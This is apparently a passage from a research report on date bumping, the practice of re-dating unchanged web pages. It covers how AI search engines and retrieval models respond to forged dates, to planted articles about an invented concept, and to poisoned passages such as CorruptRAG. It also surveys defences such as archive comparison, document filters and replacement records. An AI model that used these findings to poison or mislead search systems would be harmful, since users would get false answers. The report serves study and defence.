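A more ordinary trick is to give an unchanged page a later date, which search marketers call "date bumping". The practice is older than AI search. Search Engine Land's *Google explains how dates within search results snippets work* reports that some publishers had made stories look newer to Google News than they were, intentionally or not.

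Google (2019) told publishers that a substantially changed article can deserve a fresh date, but not to "artificially freshen" a story without adding significant information or having another compelling reason. It also told them not to delete a story and redirect readers to a slightly changed copy. In later guidance quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google asks site owners whether they are changing dates to make pages "seem fresh" when the content has hardly changed. These rules do not show how often Google enforces them.

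In *Websites Caught Lying About Their Last Updated Date*, Lancheres (2026) tried to measure how common the practice is. Lancheres works for On-Page.ai, which sells a tool for refreshing pages. The study took Google's first page of results for 50 searches in July 2026 and found 89 pages that gave an update date within the past year and had an earlier copy in the Internet Archive. It then compared each live page with its archived copy, sentence by sentence.

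| Share of sentences that changed | Pages | Cited by Google's AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% ("date-only") | 41 (46%) | 24 (59%) |
| 2% to 10% ("cosmetic") | 13 (15%) | 6 (46%) |
| Over 10% ("genuine") | 35 (39%) | 18 (51%) |

Lancheres calls the 46% a minimum. The archived copies were typically 41 days older than the stated update, and any edit made in between counts as a change. But the method can also overcount date-only updates, because it ignores edits that change only a number and very short pieces of text, such as a price in a table. A page that corrects its prices every week would count as date-only.

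This may affect the study's most striking example, a guide to savings accounts that gave five modification dates between May and July 2026, all with the same time of day to the second. In one comparison, only three sentences had changed, and each had a new "as of" date. That looks like an automatic date change, but the interest rates in the guide's tables may have changed too. An editor may also have changed a page's date after checking it and finding nothing to correct. That date would still be informative, though "last checked" would describe it better than "last updated". Seven of the nine health pages were date-only, and such checks may explain some of them.

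How much harm a date-only update does depends on the age of the competing pages. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a fact changes on average 0.1 times a year and that each source errs 5% of the time. A page with two-year-old text and today's date contradicts a page written a year ago. If today's date were accurate, the first page would be a year newer than the second and would have about a 76% chance of being right, leaving aside cases where both are wrong. Because its text is actually a year older, the chance is about 24%. If the second page were also two years old, the two would usually agree, and the false date would do little harm.

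Many cited pages look recent only because they were updated. Seer Interactive found both a publication date and a last-updated date on 4,124 pages that AI engines had cited. 72% of the pages were no more than a year old when measured from their last update, but only 42% were when measured from publication. Seer's figures do not show how much the updates changed.

### What is known about live engines

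Laboratory experiments have shown that invented dates can change a model's answers as well as its rankings, which Fang and colleagues tested. Source labels can matter more than dates. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* reports that accuracy fell by 23.6 percentage points when the web addresses of correct and misleading documents were swapped, and by 7.3 points when their dates were swapped. The comparison is rough because the two swaps used different sets of misleading documents.

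In such experiments, the model always receives the false date. A live AI search engine might ignore the date, replace it with its own estimate or check it against an older copy of the page. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how often these engines cite live pages with forged dates.

Two observational studies by companies that sell search optimisation come closest, and they disagree. Lancheres concludes from the AI Overview figures above that date bumping appears to work. The date-only pages led the genuinely updated ones by 7 percentage points, but with so few pages the margin of error is about 22 points either way. All the pages were also already on Google's first page, and the study does not show how often they would have been cited with their old dates.

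Ho (2026), in *Freshness signals in AI Overviews*, reports the opposite result for 25 client websites. Pages with bumped dates received no more citations than undated pages, and citations fell after the change on 6% of the audited pages. Ho infers that Google compares a page's date with its content. But Ho released no data and did not randomly select which pages to change. In a follow-up, Ho's agency either properly updated 11 bumped pages or restored their true dates, but kept no bumped pages unchanged for comparison.

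There is better evidence that live AI search engines cite newly published falsehoods that carry their true dates. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published 27 articles on nine public platforms in April 2026. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion, and contained distinctive phrases or numbers that the researchers could trace. Within seven days, eight of ten AI search engines, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI search, had cited an article about the invented concept.

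After an engine first cited one of these articles, an average of 63% of its later answers about the invented concept cited them, and 32% contained one of the traceable details. On the opinion question, which people had already discussed widely online, only three engines cited the articles, and 3.5% of later answers contained a traceable detail. An engine may have repeated a detail without presenting it as true.

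The researchers did not forge dates, and there were no older pages about the invented concept. The study therefore shows that engines can pick up new pages quickly, but not that they prefer new pages to old ones. It even suggests that being new does little by itself to get a page into answers. In five further comparisons, Liu and colleagues posted similar articles at the same time on a site that AI engines often cited and on one they seldom or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first every time. One of the other sites was the researchers' own blog, where even 40 posts received no citations within a week.

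Removing a false page may not end its influence immediately. Liu and colleagues deleted the original articles after eleven days, but several engines still cited them during the next four days, probably because they were using stored copies or indexes they had not yet refreshed.

### Comparing declared dates with earlier copies

A search system that keeps copies of pages can check whether a page's text changed when its date did. If the text is the same, the system can keep using the old date. According to Lancheres, Google engineers have described computing a checksum, a short fingerprint of a page's main content, for every page they crawl. It is not known whether AI Overviews use this information.

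An exact fingerprint is easy to evade because changing one word produces a new one. Comparing sentences is harder to evade, but someone must decide how much change counts as an update. In Lancheres' study, the date-only share ranged from 43% to 54% depending on how strict that limit was. Any such limit can also miss important edits, since changing "recommended" to "not recommended" alters only one sentence. A system could avoid this problem by dating each claim separately instead of giving the whole page one date.

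*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a check of that kind. A model receives a claim, its declared date and search results, and has to find the earliest reliable date on which the claim was public. The method is meant for backtesting, in which models forecast past events and must not see later information. It could also expose an old claim on a re-dated page. If a page dated this month named Columbus as Jordan Harris's team, the search might show that the claim was already public in August 2024. The claim could still be true, but the page would no longer deserve extra weight for being new.

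The check requires an earlier copy. Lancheres found usable archive copies for 72% of the articles in the study, and better-known sites had better coverage. A forger can also move old text to a new address, so a system has to compare texts as well as addresses.

A more basic limit is that comparing dates can catch old text with a new date but not new false text with an accurate date. Liu and colleagues' articles would have passed this check, as would a CorruptRAG passage published today. For such pages, Liu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to recent posts on open platforms and looking for groups of similar posts published together. They tested neither idea, and the first would also slow the spread of true news.

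A model can also assess each document before a second step writes the answer. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail* tested such a filter, which judged relevance, reliability and whether the document met the question's requirements. The table gives its results on the two hardest mixtures described earlier, which include re-dated and invented pages.

| Model | Addresses shown: no filter | Addresses shown: filter | Addresses hidden: no filter | Addresses hidden: filter |
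|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43.1% | 57.6% | 34.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.1% | 59.0% | 34.7% | 43.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.8% | 19.8% | 28.6% | 18.9% |

The filter helped two models considerably and harmed the third. Some of the gain came from web addresses that were unrealistically easy to distrust, such as "totally-real-news.info". With addresses hidden, the two models it helped still gained 8 or 9 points, so the filter must also have used the documents' content or dates. The results do not separate re-dated pages from invented claims, so they do not show how well the filter catches forged dates. When the only misleading documents were outdated or off-target pages, the filter changed these two models' scores by −3.5 to +0.7 points.

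### Giving dates less weight on stable questions

If a system ignores dates on questions whose answers cannot change, false dates won't help a forger on those questions. The loss in accuracy can be small, as it was for the *FRESCO* reranker trained on both changing and stable questions.

Ignoring a page's age on stable questions might lose information if newer pages tended to come from better sources. The citation data of Zhen and colleagues show little sign of this, at least for Chinese AI search. Among the pages the engines cited, age had almost no correlation (0.069) with a commercial score of page quality. But the engines had already selected these pages, so the correlation could be stronger across the whole web.

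The limit works only as well as the system's judgement of which answers can change, and even the best classifier in the test by Pletenev and colleagues made mistakes. If the system treats a changing fact as stable, it loses the evidence that would have favoured the current answer, while the opposite mistake can let forged dates influence its answer.

The model can still read the dates when it writes the answer, even if the ranking formula gives them zero weight. Telling it to ignore them may not work, since a similar instruction about collection dates barely helped five open-weight models. Removing the date fields is more reliable, but it leaves years and update wording in the text. A system could treat "outdated" as a warning sign when a passage applies the word to something that cannot change, such as the winner of the 1930 World Cup. Nobody appears to have tested this check against CorruptRAG.

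This approach offers no protection for questions whose answers change over time. These include questions about prices and product recommendations, where a seller may have the most to gain from looking current.

### Recording which document replaced which

If someone records which documents in a collection replace others, there is no need to infer this from dates. That inference can fail, as when Ahmed and colleagues' date-based reranker never selected the current document when the dates were wrong. Shah and colleagues (November 2026) tested how well language models use such a record and what happens when it has gaps.

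They used the technical standards of the Internet Engineering Task Force, known as RFCs. The official index states whether a newer RFC replaces an older one or only updates part of it, in which case the older one stays in force. Four models acted as judges of answers that somebody else had supposedly written. Every question asked which document specified a certain technology on a certain date, and every answer cited one document. For each of 48 replacements, the judges saw these cases:

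| Case | Document the answer cites | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old RFC, after its replacement | No |
| Control | The new RFC, on the same date | Yes |
| Date control | The old RFC, before the new one existed | Yes |
| Decoy | An older RFC that a newer one updates but does not replace | Yes |

The date control identifies judges that reject any old document, whatever date the question names. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also rejected 43 of 48 date controls. The four judges in the main test rejected at most three.

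The decoy identifies judges that assume a newer document on the same subject must be a replacement. A rule that always preferred the newer document would catch all 48 faults but wrongly reject all 48 decoys. The main argument for keeping a record is that dates alone cannot distinguish faults from decoys.

The judges also saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, with no sentence mentioning the replacement. When they were also given a correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple program that looked up the document in the record would have caught all 48.

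Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The next table shows how many of these errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Labelled unverified | With a warning of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
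| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Gemini went from catching nearly every fault to catching one, although it still had both texts. When the judges missed a fault, they nearly always passed the answer without comment. A second random set of deletions, half of them the same as before, produced the same pattern.

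A false statement in the record does not explain the whole drop, because even when the record contained the true statement "No replacement recorded", the judges caught far fewer faults than from the texts alone. Gemini had sometimes noticed the conflict between the record and the texts. When Shah and colleagues let judges report it, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, while the others did so for at most three.

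Labelling the record as an unverified note from an automated tool restored 17 of the 22 catches that Gemini had lost and all of those that GPT-5.5 had lost. A warning that the record might omit replacements worked about equally well. Claude returned to its text-only level with either the label or the warning, but it had lost only eight catches, so the recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered few of its lost catches.

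The unverified label brought back the false alarms as well as the catches. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8 of the 48 decoys when it had only the texts, none when it also had the "in force" record, and 10 when that record was labeled unverified. The record was right about every decoy, so the label seems to have made the judges disregard the record instead of weighing it against the texts.

Based on these counts, a system might catch more faults if a program first rejected every document that the record lists as replaced, and the model then judged the remaining answers without seeing the record. With half the replacements missing from the record, this would have caught 47 of the 48 faults with Gemini or GPT-5.5, 41 with Claude and 37 with Gemma. When the models saw the "in force" record themselves, Gemini caught 25, GPT-5.5 and Claude 33 each, and Gemma 23. The arrangement would also have raised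 false alarms on 6 to 9 of the 48 decoys.

These results may not carry over to other collections. A new RFC often repeats much of the old one's title and abstract, and the judges seem to have relied on that resemblance. Without a record, Gemma caught 29 of the 33 replacements with nearly identical titles but only 2 of the other 15. A contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes. Gaps in real records are also less random than the gaps in this test. Records that lag behind events will most often miss the latest replacements, which readers need most. The test included no GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

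RFCs have an editor who keeps the index, but most of the web has no equivalent. A system that built its own record from statements on web pages would again be trusting publishers, who can claim that a page replaces an earlier source as easily as they can change its date. CorruptRAG's passages already make much the same claim.
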